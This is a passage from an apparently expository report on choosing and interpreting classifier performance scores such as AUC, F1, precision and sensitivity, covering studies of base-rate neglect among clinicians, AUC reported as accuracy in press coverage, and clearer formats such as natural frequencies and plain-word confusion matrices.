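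One paper compares several models for deciding whether to prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, including one tuned to a risk threshold of 2%. Guidelines for this decision have used thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Over all thresholds, the tuned model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, where lower is better. Between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than that of the other models. A developer who relied on the overall Brier score would have discarded the model that works best for this decision.

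### The dispute over rare targets

Accuracy makes a tool look better than it is when its target is rare, so many developers turn to F1. Olczak, Pavlopoulos and colleagues call F1 well suited to problems in which one group is much larger than the other (*Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians*, 2021). Others report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. In the 2024 survey, this area appeared in 27.7% of the health papers and 2.9% of those at FAccT.

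*Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-humorous guide to bad practice, goes further and advises against AUC when the groups are very unequal in size, as with rare targets, or when the number of false positives matters more than the percentage. In the hospital example, the 495 false alarms barely lower the AUC because they are spread over 9,900 healthy patients. A reader who saw only the AUC of 0.96 would be unlikely to guess that most flags were wrong.

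Van Calster and colleagues answer that AUC is not misleading, because it is meant only to measure how well a tool separates two groups. No AUC value can show that a tool is useful, whether the target is rare or common. They also object that F1 and the precision-recall area ignore true negatives, which usually matter in medicine because each one may be a healthy woman spared a major operation. They make an exception for tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where nobody can count the true negatives.

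How rare a disease is depends on the population, while the harm of missing a case depends on the disease and its treatment. A rare disease may be deadly or trivial, so its base rate alone cannot determine how a score should weigh missed cases against false alarms.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how correcting a ranking mistake changes AUC and the precision-recall area. Suppose a tool ranks a healthy patient just above an ill one. Swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a team that will act on only the highest-ranked cases and needs to avoid false alarms. It is poorly suited to screening for a dangerous disease, where the most harmful mistake is ranking ill patients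 near the bottom of the list.

This emphasis on the top can also disadvantage a group with a lower base rate. In a simulation, McDermott and colleagues improved a model step by step for two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%. Choosing each step by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by the precision-recall area mainly benefited the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, choosing by the precision-recall area also made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Tests on four real data sets supported the prediction where the groups' base rates differed more, but gave mixed results where they were similar.

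One study searched more than 1.5 million papers, with the help of language models, for the origin of the belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure for rare targets. Many papers that repeated the belief gave no source for it or cited papers that had not argued it.

The critics have the better case against F1 as a summary, but the defenders are right that AUC alone leaves out what many reviewers most need to know. Reporting precision at the intended threshold and expected base rate would give reviewers that information directly. Precision falls with the base rate, so Olczak and colleagues' description of it as "less affected by class imbalances" is true only in the sense that a large number of true negatives cannot inflate it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without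 the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false alarms. They accept precision and negative predictive value as optional additions.

### Habit, comparison and ambition

Fields differ in their preferred scores as well as in their terms. One example is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Flores and colleagues trace the curve from post-war radar research to experiments on human perception, and then to radiology, where doctors faced the similar problem of spotting blurry tumours on X-rays. A 1989 paper proposed it for machine learning. Many popular methods at the time produced badly calibrated numbers, so a score that depended only on ranking was convenient for their developers. Better ways to correct calibration are now widespread, but AUC remains the usual score in clinical research.

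Once a field has settled on a score, newcomers have good reason to use it. Minhas and colleagues observe that researchers usually have to claim that their method is at least as good as any published before, which is hard to do without reporting the score that earlier papers used. They warn that such comparisons are fair only if the methods use the same data and are tuned equally carefully. They also complain that scores chosen for other specialists may be of little use to the people who need the tool. A biologist who wants to narrow millions of proteins down to a handful needs to know how reliable the tool's top predictions are, which a general accuracy figure does not show.

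Developers' wish to look good affects the values of their scores as well as which scores they report. Many papers call an AUC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 good or excellent, and above 0.9 outstanding, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, suspected that the cut-offs had become targets. They extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and compared their distribution with a smooth curve. They found more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer than expected just below.

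The pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that does not select papers for their impact. This suggests that researchers cause at least part of it, and that it does not come only from journals rejecting papers with lower values. White and colleagues list ways to push a value up, such as trying hundreds of models and reporting the best, or removing patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Some researchers do these things believing they are standard practice. The sharp jumps at three round numbers are hard to explain unless some values were inflated, although the study cannot show which ones, and nobody knows exactly what the distribution would look like without inflation.

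### Asking people which errors matter

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, notes that developers have little formal guidance on choosing a score beyond a few defaults. He proposes metric elicitation, which infers the score from the preferences of someone who understands the consequences, such as a doctor or a group of ethicists. People are often inaccurate when they rate a classifier on an absolute scale, so in this method they only choose which of two confusion matrices they prefer.

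The simplest version assumes that the person values a classifier by a weighted sum:

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

Here TN and TP are shares of all cases, and a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. A person with a = 0.1 values a true positive nine times as much as a true negative, and so considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms. If the model's probabilities are correct, the best classifier for that person flags everyone with a probability of at least a. Finding the weight is therefore the same task as finding the person's favourite threshold, which the method does by a search:

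1. The program takes a trained model and calculates the confusion matrix for each of five thresholds, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. It shows the person the matrices for neighbouring thresholds in pairs, which makes four comparisons.
3. It keeps the half of the range around the preferred threshold. Someone who prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, for instance, has a favourite somewhere between 0 and 0.5.
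4. It divides that half in the same way and repeats the comparisons until the range is narrower than a set limit. The middle of the final range is the estimate of a.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try this with real users. They recruited ten university-educated people aged 25 to 28, half of whom had no knowledge of machine learning. Participants used a web page to compare pairs of cancer classifiers, shown as flow charts and bar charts with results per 100 patients. The search stopped when the range was 0.05 or less, which takes five rounds of four comparisons.

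The weight on true positives ranged from 0.64 to 0.97. The participant with the lowest weight treated a missed cancer as being as bad as about two false alarms, and the one with the highest, about 31. Each participant then compared 15 more randomly chosen pairs, and the inferred score predicted between 73% and 100% of their choices. For nine of the ten participants, it predicted more than 85%.

These figures are hard to judge because Ali and colleagues had no rival method to compare them with. A crude rule such as "prefer the classifier with fewer misses" might also have predicted many of the choices. The interviews support the approach better. All ten participants said that missing cancers was worse than raising false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two classifiers than to put a number on the harm from each kind of error. They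 also asked for sensitivity alongside the counts, and for a description of what each error would mean for a patient.

Ten young graduates cannot represent the patients or suspects whom a tool affects, and the method does not settle whose weight should count when people disagree. It is also unclear whether a weight inferred from one set of charts applies elsewhere. With their inferred weights, two of the participants would choose the original threshold for the hospital's tool and six would choose the higher one. The other two counted a miss as only about two false alarms, so a tool that flags nobody would score better by their weights. They probably would not accept this result if someone showed them the 100 missed patients.

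## How reviewers misread the scores

Even when a developer chooses a suitable score and reports it correctly, a reviewer may think it measures something else. Researchers have studied such mistakes since the 1970s, mostly by giving doctors and medical students short problems about test results. They have also asked members of the public to judge a tool after watching it work, which leads to a different kind of error.

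### Accuracy as the chance that a flag is right

A test's accuracy is the share of all the people tested whom it classifies correctly. Someone who hears that a test is 99% accurate may wrongly conclude that a person it flags is 99% likely to be ill. When the disease is rare, nearly all the correct classifications are of healthy people the test left unflagged, so accuracy can be high even if many of the people it flags are healthy. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics of their research on face recognition, gives a standard example from introductory statistics courses. If a test is 99% accurate and 1% of the population has the disease, about half of the people it flags are healthy.

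The test's precision is 50% whether most of its errors are missed cases or false alarms. Of the hospital's 10,000 patients, 100 are ill, and an accuracy of 99% means 100 errors. If the test misses 30 ill patients, it finds 70, and the other 70 errors are false alarms. If it misses five, it finds 95 and raises 95 false alarms.

If a tool is less accurate than a rule that flags nobody, more than half of its flags are wrong. Its errors outnumber the positive cases, and missed cases count towards both totals, so its false alarms must outnumber its true positives. A reviewer can apply this test knowing only the accuracy and the base rate, if both describe the same population.

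Non-expert reviewers often misread accuracy scores. KDnuggets' *Accuracy Fallacy*, an opinion article about press coverage of machine learning, discusses an algorithm that newspapers said could spot a future bestseller with 80% accuracy. Its developers tested it on a set of books that was half bestsellers, but only about one in 200 books in their study was destined to become a bestseller. At that base rate, a manuscript the algorithm picked out had less than a 2% chance of success.

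It is unclear how often people misread accuracy in this way. In *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies of doctors, nurses, students and other health professionals. Nearly all the studies dealt with sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values. Only one covered an overall measure of performance, the ROC curve, and only by asking doctors whether they used it.

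### Giving the sensitivity instead of the precision

There is much better evidence that people confuse sensitivity, the chance that an ill person is flagged, with precision, the chance that a flagged person is ill. Both are conditional probabilities, and people who confuse them reverse the condition. It is like concluding that most tall people play professional basketball because most professional basketball players are tall.

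In a well-known problem that Eddy published in 1982, a woman has a 1% risk of breast cancer before a mammogram suggests that she has it. Mammography flags 79.2% of women with cancer and correctly clears 90.4% of women without it, so her chance of having cancer is 7.7%. Eddy gave the problem to what he called an informal group of about 100 physicians, according to *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*. *Explaining computation of predictive values* reports that 95 of 100 physicians put her chance between 70% and 80%.

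The physicians' answers were about ten times too high and close to the sensitivity, which suggests that they mistook the probability of a positive result given cancer for the probability of cancer given a positive result. If they had instead ignored the 1% risk and treated cancer and no cancer as equally likely, they would have answered 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.096), or 89%. The group was informal, so its answers are weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

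Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, gave a similar problem to a much larger group. In their online survey, 681 French-speaking medical students and doctors estimated how likely a patient was to have Covid after testing positive on a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The correct answer was 26%, which implies that about 0.4% of those tested had Covid. 15% of respondents came within five percentage points of the correct answer, while 38% came within one point of 90%, the test's sensitivity.

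When respondents chose the definition of precision from four options, 76% of those who answered picked the right one, yet a third of these people still gave the sensitivity as their answer to the problem. Lakhlifi and colleagues suggest that the two are easy to confuse because both definitions involve sick patients and positive results. A small subgroup with more training in mathematics or research did no better than the rest.

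The survey also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who answered correctly averaged 86, and those who gave the sensitivity averaged 84. People whose wrong answers were close to neither the sensitivity nor the specificity averaged only 71. They were also more likely to say they would look for help in real life (84%, against 75% of those who gave one of the two scores). Asking reviewers whether they are sure they understood a figure would therefore catch some mistakes, but probably not the mistake of giving the sensitivity as the answer.

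The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media. Most were students and only 156 were practising physicians, so the percentages may not hold for doctors in general. But the cluster of answers at 90% is hard to explain any other way. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* (2024), a trial of teaching methods, also describes the confusion as common among medical students and professionals.

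### Leaving out the base rate

People who distinguish the two probabilities can still go wrong by ignoring how rare the target is, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. A reader who neglects the base rate completely treats ill and healthy people as equally common and considers only how much more often the test flags the ill ones.

Ignoring the base rate in the Covid problem gives 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%. Another 11% of respondents answered within one percentage point of 99%. Lakhlifi and colleagues count them as having confused precision with specificity, which was 99%, but they may have ignored the base rate instead, since both mistakes give almost the same answer here. A separate question provides more direct evidence, as 32% of those who answered it failed to identify the base rate as necessary for calculating precision.

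Whiting and colleagues found 22 studies that tested whether health professionals could combine a base rate with a test's performance. In the 13 that reported how many participants answered correctly, the share ranged from 0% to 61%. After a positive result, most people overestimated the chance of disease. In the one study that asked only about a negative result, 56% of participants thought the disease was more likely after the result than before it.

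Experience did not reliably help. Two studies found no difference between students and qualified doctors, and in another, newly qualified doctors got 29% correct, compared with 15% for experienced ones. But two studies found that doctors with research experience gave better estimates. The 24 studies differed too much for Whiting and colleagues to combine their results, and there was no accepted tool for rating the quality of such studies.

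Some professionals appear to believe that false positives do not happen. *Explaining computation of predictive values* describes a study of AIDS counsellors talking to low-risk clients. Most assured clients that false positives never occurred, and half said that a positive result made infection certain.

A reader may also use the right method with the wrong base rate. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) surveyed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about imaginary patients. Before any test, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 10%, compared with 0.2% in the research evidence. For cervical cancer, it was 5%, compared with 0.01%. If the hospital's tool tested for a disease with a base rate of 0.2%, its precision would be 3.5%, but a reviewer who assumed a base rate of 10% would calculate 67% without making an arithmetic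 error. A committee needs the developer to state the expected base rate, because even people who work with the condition every day may guess it badly.

### Mixing up sensitivity and specificity

Health professionals are fairly good at recognising the definitions of sensitivity and specificity. In the multiple-choice and similar tests that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, 76% to 88% correctly identified sensitivity and 80% to 88% specificity. Precision was harder to recognise, and in one study 61% identified its definition, compared with 76% for sensitivity.

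Producing a definition is much harder than recognising one. In another study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and precision. When researchers interviewed them, only one could define precision, one could explain some aspects of sensitivity, and none could define specificity. A reviewer at a meeting is in a similar position, having to recall the definitions rather than choose them as in the multiple-choice test, unless they are printed next to the figures.

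In a study by Lakhlifi and colleagues, 16% of those who answered the definition questions chose the definition of sensitivity when asked about specificity, and 6% did the reverse. A reviewer who swapped the two scores for a tool with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity would expect it to catch nearly every case and raise many false alarms. The tool actually misses four in ten cases and rarely flags a healthy person.

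Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, watched people make such mistakes while reading three reviews of diagnostic tests from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes summaries of medical research. The 21 readers included general practitioners and other clinicians, health economists, policy makers and people who write systematic reviews. Each imagined sitting on a policy committee that was considering the tests, read one review, and thought aloud about what to report back.

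One general practitioner said, "I always get specificity and sensitivity mixed up", and recalled having to look them up every time. A radiologist drew a two-by-two table to work out the difference, described sensitivity as though it were precision, and gave up on specificity.

Several readers mixed up which score matters for confirming a disease and which matters for excluding it. Doctors want high specificity to confirm a disease, because a highly specific test rarely flags healthy people, which makes a positive result more likely to be right. They want high sensitivity to exclude a disease. Many people expect the opposite, and some readers dismissed a highly specific test as useless for confirming a disease because its sensitivity was low. One of these readers had previously taken part in research on diagnostic tests.

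Knowledge of other kinds of research sometimes led to further mistakes. In trials that compare treatments, researchers often report a ratio, and a range of uncertainty that includes 1 means that the treatments may not differ. A few clinicians applied this rule to sensitivity and concluded that a test was poor because its range reached 1.00, which means 100% sensitivity. Others misunderstood the reference standard, the trusted test that researchers use to establish who is ill. They thought it was a competing test and that the review was meant to show which of the two was better.

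Readers who misunderstood something in the abstract often still misunderstood it when they finished reading. Clinicians with little experience of systematic reviews skipped the methods and results, which they found difficult or irrelevant, so they missed the passages that might have corrected them. One of the three reviews gave its results as the numbers of patients missed and wrongly treated, and even readers who struggled with percentages understood these immediately.

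### AUC reported as accuracy

In 2018, Wang and Kosinski published a study of whether software could infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They collected 35,326 photographs from a dating website and trained a model to distinguish gay from straight people. With five photographs of each person, the model scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Inverse, an online magazine, reported that the model would get men's orientation "correct 91 percent of the time".

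The 91% was an AUC, which means that when the model is given photographs of two men, one known to be gay and the other straight, it gives the gay man the higher score 91% of the time. Classifying a single man of unknown orientation, who is probably straight, is much harder. KDnuggets mostly blames the researchers, because their abstract called the figure "accuracy".

In their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang describe what a model with this AUC would do with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. They give the number of gay men among the 10, 30 and 100 men the model ranks highest. The other scores can be calculated from these counts.

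| Men flagged | Gay men among them | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined | 0% | 93.0% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% | 93.8% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% | 94.6% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% | 92.4% |

No threshold in the table has an accuracy of 91%. Accuracy barely changes across thresholds, while precision falls from 90% for the top 10 men to 47% for the top 100. A reader who took 91% as the chance that a flagged man was gay would be about right for the top 10 but would greatly overestimate the chance for the top 100.

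The table also casts doubt on an objection to the study and on Kosinski and Wang's reply. Critics pointed out that calling every man straight would be 93% accurate, which they took to be better than the model's 91%, but the 91% is an AUC. Kosinski and Wang also treated the two scores as interchangeable, conceding the point and replying that accuracy is a poor measure when one group is small. On their own figures, flagging the top 30 men gives an accuracy of 94.6%, so the model can be more accurate than calling every man straight.

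A KDnuggets article lists similar cases. Newspapers reported that a model could identify criminals from their faces with 90% accuracy, and that a Google model could predict deaths in hospital with 95% accuracy, but both figures were AUCs. The article suggests that researchers may have misused the word deliberately to attract publicity. Its examples show that the word misleads journalists, but they cannot show intent, because researchers may have used "accuracy" in its loose everyday sense.

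Press reports also cannot show how often a reviewer would make the same mistake. Whiting and colleagues found no study that had tested whether health professionals understand AUC. In the study that covered ROC curves, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used them. Most reviewers probably don't know what an AUC means, and seeing it written as a percentage labelled "accuracy" gives them the wrong idea.

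### Judging a tool by watching it

Developers often demonstrate a tool as well as report its scores. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can estimate accuracy from what they see. The participants were 225 members of the public, recruited online, who needed no special knowledge. Each read 30 sentences that shoppers had written about either a laptop or a jacket, each labelled as describing one or the other. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and, at the end, estimated how many of the 30 labels were correct.

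The labels came from five imaginary classifiers, each shown to a different group of 45 people. Two of the classifiers made no mistakes. The other three labelled the same sentences and each made eight mistakes, an accuracy of 73%, but on different kinds of sentence. One got easy sentences wrong, such as a request for pockets and a hood, which it labelled as a laptop. Another got sentences wrong that most people, but not all, could classify. The third made its mistakes on sentences that could have described either product, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

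| Classifier | Actual accuracy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Mistakes on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Mistakes on ambiguous sentences | 73% | 78% |
| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

Participants noticed obvious mistakes and overlooked others. The third classifier labeled only two of the ten ambiguous sentences correctly, yet participants agreed with 67% of its labels for these sentences. Several said they accepted the label whenever they were in doubt. But doubt later made them underestimate the perfect classifier, which seemed much less accurate to them when some of its sentences were ambiguous. Part of this underestimate may come from the experiment's attention checks, which told participants to answer "no" to two items that looked like the others.

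The participants' estimates were never far off, and choosing between laptops and jackets is very different from forecasting crime. But the participants could usually judge for themselves whether a label was right, which many reviewers cannot do. A reviewer who watches a tool forecast whether someone will reoffend within two years cannot see a mistake. Any plausible-sounding forecast is like the ambiguous sentences, for which people tended to trust the label.

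A short demonstration is also a poor sample. If 1% of patients are ill, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including no ill patients, in which case the audience would learn nothing about the tool's sensitivity. If the developer picks the cases, the audience sees only what the developer wanted to show.

Papenmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants reported more trust in a system when its stated accuracy was high. The effect weakened when they saw the system perform worse than stated. Other studies found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was better than human forecasters. A committee that reads a high accuracy figure but never sees the tool's results would have nothing to weaken its first impression.

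### Which mistakes people notice and accept

All the imaginary classifiers made as many mistakes on laptops as on jackets, so the experiment could not compare the effects of false alarms and misses. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose work Papenmeier and colleagues also summarise, did compare them, using software that found meeting requests in emails and scheduled the meetings. Users thought a version tuned to avoid false alarms was less accurate than one tuned to avoid misses, and they minded the misses more. Other researchers had argued, without testing it, that users generally mind false alarms more.

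Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, found that whether people prefer precision or sensitivity depends on what happens after a flag. They asked 50 people to rate how acceptable they would find imaginary household and office systems at different levels of precision and sensitivity. For each system, respondents read up to 16 descriptions that gave its performance as counts. In one, an electricity monitor correctly reported eight out of ten uses of a clothes dryer and twice reported the dryer when another appliance was running.

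Kay and colleagues used the ratings to estimate a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people care only about sensitivity and 1 means that they care only about precision. People rated two versions of a burglar alarm that recognised members of the household. The weight was 0.42 for the version that texted the owner and 0.53 for the version that called the police. People tolerated more false alarms when each one required only a glance at a phone. The estimate for the police version was too uncertain to show that people valued precision more than sensitivity, but the difference between the two versions was clearer.

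The classifier was the same in both versions, so a committee needs to know what officers or doctors will do with a flag before it can decide whether a given precision is acceptable. The respondents also imagined themselves as the owners of the alarm, and they might have answered differently as the guest the police came to question.

In a second survey, Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the weather forecasts they used in Seattle, where the accuracy of the forecasts was known. When asked directly, 88% said that unexpected rain was worse than rain that was forecast but never came. But the weight inferred from their ratings was 0.46, only slightly in favour of sensitivity. Those who thought unexpected rain was worse did not necessarily think it was much worse.

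The respondents also rated real forecasts more leniently than imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy had less effect on their ratings of the real ones. People who already use a tool may accept performance that they would have rejected in a hypothetical one. If this is true of committees, they would judge a tool less strictly at its renewal than at its first approval.

### Wording or ability

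Some psychologists doubt that the classic problems show an inability to reason about probability. They argue that percentages of different groups are an unhelpful way to present the information. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found in 1998 that doctors answered correctly 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time when it used counts of people. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a 2015 review, describes nearly two decades of debate about why counts help. It reports general agreement that people do better when they can see how the groups fit inside one another, for instance that the true positives are among the flagged cases.

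A large part of the failure must come from the wording, because the same kind of doctors answered in both conditions. But more than half of the answers were still wrong with the better wording, and the improvement was smaller in the 2023 survey. In that survey, Lakhlifi and colleagues gave half of their respondents counts and half percentages, and 21% found the right answer with counts, compared with 9% with percentages. The share who reversed the conditional and gave the sensitivity was 36% with counts and 41% with percentages, a difference that could be due to chance. Wording therefore does not seem to account for most of these reversals.

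The choice of problems may also exaggerate the errors. Whiting and colleagues note that most studies used rare diseases or tests too weak to settle the diagnosis. Earlier experiments had found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, so problems with weak evidence will mostly produce overestimates. If half of the hospital's patients were ill, precision would be 94.7%, and a reader who mistook the sensitivity of 90% for the precision would be nearly right. At a base rate of 1%, the same reader would be wrong by 75 percentage points. Tools that look for rare events have low base rates, so the difficult problems are realistic for people who review those tools.

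How members of the public compare with doctors is less clear. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* (2023) says that the general population has the same difficulties with test results, and that many patients overestimate their risk of disease as a result. Lay reviewers are therefore likely to struggle too. This does not justify applying a figure such as 15% correct to them, because they have less training but may also have fewer half-remembered rules to misapply.

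### From single readers to committees

The study by Zhelev and colleagues came closest to a reviewer's situation, because its readers had a realistic document and a committee to report to, though the committee was imaginary. The readers worked alone, usually for less than an hour, and could not question the people who had written the review. Only 46 of the more than 1,200 people invited offered to take part, and they tended to know more than most about diagnostic tests and research methods.

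A real committee might do better than the people in these experiments. Members of the West Midlands committee can question the force's data scientists, and a member who understands precision can explain it to the others. But discussion could also spread a mistake. In the French survey, people who mistakenly gave the sensitivity were as confident as people who were right, so confidence would not have helped colleagues decide whom to believe. None of these experiments let people discuss their answers first, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger.

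The experiments also measured answers and ratings, not committee decisions. A member who believes that 90% of flags are right, when only 15% are, might still reject a tool over privacy or fairness, or approve it for a use in which false alarms do little harm. Interviews with members of police committees record what they find difficult, but not how they would have voted if they had seen different figures. Researchers could test this by giving similar committees proposals that differ only in the tool's scores and comparing their recommendations.

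## Presentations that make the scores easier to read

Developers can present the same results in ways that leave reviewers less to work out. The best-studied way is natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single population, such as 9 of 10 ill patients and 50 of 990 healthy ones. Researchers have also tried plainer labels, new kinds of chart and packs of cards. Most of these help, but in nearly every experiment a large share of answers were still wrong.

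### The same problem in percentages and in counts

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) ask how likely someone with fresh needle pricks is to be addicted to heroin, and give the problem in both percentages and counts. In the percentage version, 0.01% of a population are addicted, and 100% of addicted people have fresh needle pricks, as do 0.19% of everyone else. In the count version, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted, and all 10 have needle pricks, as do 190 of the other 99,990.

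| Step | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the share not addicted: 100% − 0.01% = 99.99% | Add everyone with needle pricks: 10 + 190 = 200 |
| 2 | Find the share addicted and pricked: 100% × 0.01% = 0.01% | Divide: 10 / 200 = 5% |
| 3 | Find the share not addicted but pricked: 0.19% × 99.99% = 0.19% | |
| 4 | Add the two shares: 0.01% + 0.19% = 0.20% | |
| 5 | Divide: 0.01% / 0.20% = 5% | |

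Counts save the reader three steps because the problem's writer has already done the multiplication. They also include the base rate. Only 10 people are both addicted and pricked because addiction is rare, so even a reader who never thinks about the base rate takes it into account. Developers often report specificity instead of the false positive rate, and this adds a sixth step to the percentage version.

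The counts must all come from the same population. If a developer rescaled both groups in the hospital example to 100 patients each, the tool would flag 90 of the ill patients and 5 of the healthy ones. A reader who added these counts would conclude that 90 of 95 flags, or 94.7%, were right, when the true figure is 15.4%.

Percentages are easier than counts to apply to a group of a different size. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports an experiment in which the question sometimes asked about a different number of people than the data described. In those cases, participants did better when the question asked for a probability than when it asked for a count, regardless of how the data were presented. A developer can avoid this mismatch by giving counts for the number of cases the hospital or police force expects in a year.

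### Why most people still fail

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis that set out to reconcile 20 years of research on natural frequencies. According to Weber and colleagues, it found that on average 4% of participants solved such problems when the numbers were given as percentages and 24% when they were given as counts, so 76% still failed with counts.

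Weber and colleagues suspected that many people convert the counts back into percentages. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and another in counts. The students wrote down every calculation, could use a calculator and had no time limit.

Of the students who received counts, 49% converted them into percentages, but only 18% of those who received percentages converted them into counts. The next table shows the results for the heroin problem.

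| Form of the problem | Form the student calculated in | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues blame habit, because German schools teach students to calculate with probabilities and their textbooks use counts less and less in the later years. But the students chose their own method, so the ones who used counts may have understood the problem better. Counts also helped much less with the second problem, about drunk drivers, which had less convenient numbers. There, 22% answered correctly with counts and 19% with percentages.

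Counts may also be least useful to people who struggle with numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

All these experiments measured whether people could calculate the answer, which a committee shouldn't have to do. The hospital's developer can give the answer directly by writing "of the 585 patients the tool flagged, 90 were ill."

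### Icon arrays and cards

An icon array shows one symbol for each person and colours the symbols by group. For the hospital's tool, an array of 1,000 symbols would show about nine ill patients flagged, one missed and 50 healthy patients wrongly flagged. Weber and colleagues cite several studies in which icon arrays, tree diagrams and similar pictures improved people's answers, and note an exception, a study by Micallef and colleagues. In their own study, Weber and colleagues gave students a tree diagram or an instruction to draw one with every problem, and about 72% of the answers were still wrong.

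People may do better if they can move around cards that represent the cases. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* describes experiments in which participants who handled such cards reasoned better without any training, whether the problem used counts or probabilities. Having the cases laid out in a countable form did not fully explain the improvement. A committee could sort such cards during a meeting, although with a base rate of 1% it would need 100 cards to include one ill patient.

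### Plain words in the confusion matrix

The experiments above used word problems. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested the confusion matrix, the table that developers use. Their example was COMPAS, a US tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. They counted scores above 4 out of 10 as "high risk" and compared them with arrests over the next two years.

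Seven university students from non-technical subjects and 102 people recruited online first looked at a standard confusion matrix. All seven students and 98% of the online group had trouble with the terms "true positive", "false positive", "true negative" and "false negative". One participant asked whether "true" meant "positive positive", and another said that whoever had presented the data this way should be fired.

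The table's layout also caused problems. In the online group, 54% could not tell which way to read the table, for instance whether a cell showed reoffenders whom the tool had labelled high risk or defendants labelled high risk who had reoffended. Another 45% said the nested headings confused them, and some of them read "positive" as "true positive". About 10% found it hard to compare quantities, especially between two groups of defendants.

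Shen and colleagues then held a workshop with designers, a psychologist, a former journalist and others, and settled on four alternatives. One kept the table but replaced the technical terms with phrases such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the same plain words in a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart. Arrows in the flow chart led from the tool's label to what the defendants later did.

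In the main experiment, 483 online participants who had never heard of a confusion matrix each saw one randomly chosen version. They answered 11 questions, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated how easy the version was to understand.

| Version | Correct answers (of 11) | Rated ease (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with plain words | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram | 8.20 | 5.05 |
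| Bar chart | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain words clearly improved both measures. The flow chart improved the score further, but participants did not find it easier than the table with plain words. The overall differences between that table and the tree diagram or bar chart could be due to chance.

The plain-word table mainly helped participants find numbers, which the total scores don't show. On the four questions that only required finding a number, the average rose from 2.75 to 3.58 correct. On four others that required comparing two groups or working out a percentage, it rose only from 2.63 to 2.86, which could be due to chance. The flow chart did improve scores on these harder questions, by another 0.30. Only one of the 11 questions was about precision. Participants had to give the percentage of people labelled high risk who did not reoffend, and the published results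 combine this question with three others.

How well people felt they had understood was therefore a poor guide to what they had learned. With the plain words, participants rated ease more than two points higher on a seven-point scale and answered about one and a half more questions correctly. The flow chart helped participants without their noticing. Some found it unfamiliar, and one of those who saw a new design said a table would have been easier to read. If a committee chooses the format it likes best, it might well reject the one that would help it most.

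*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result from Cheng and colleagues, who explained a university admissions algorithm to members of the public. People who were shown the algorithm's inner workings understood it better but did not think they understood it better.

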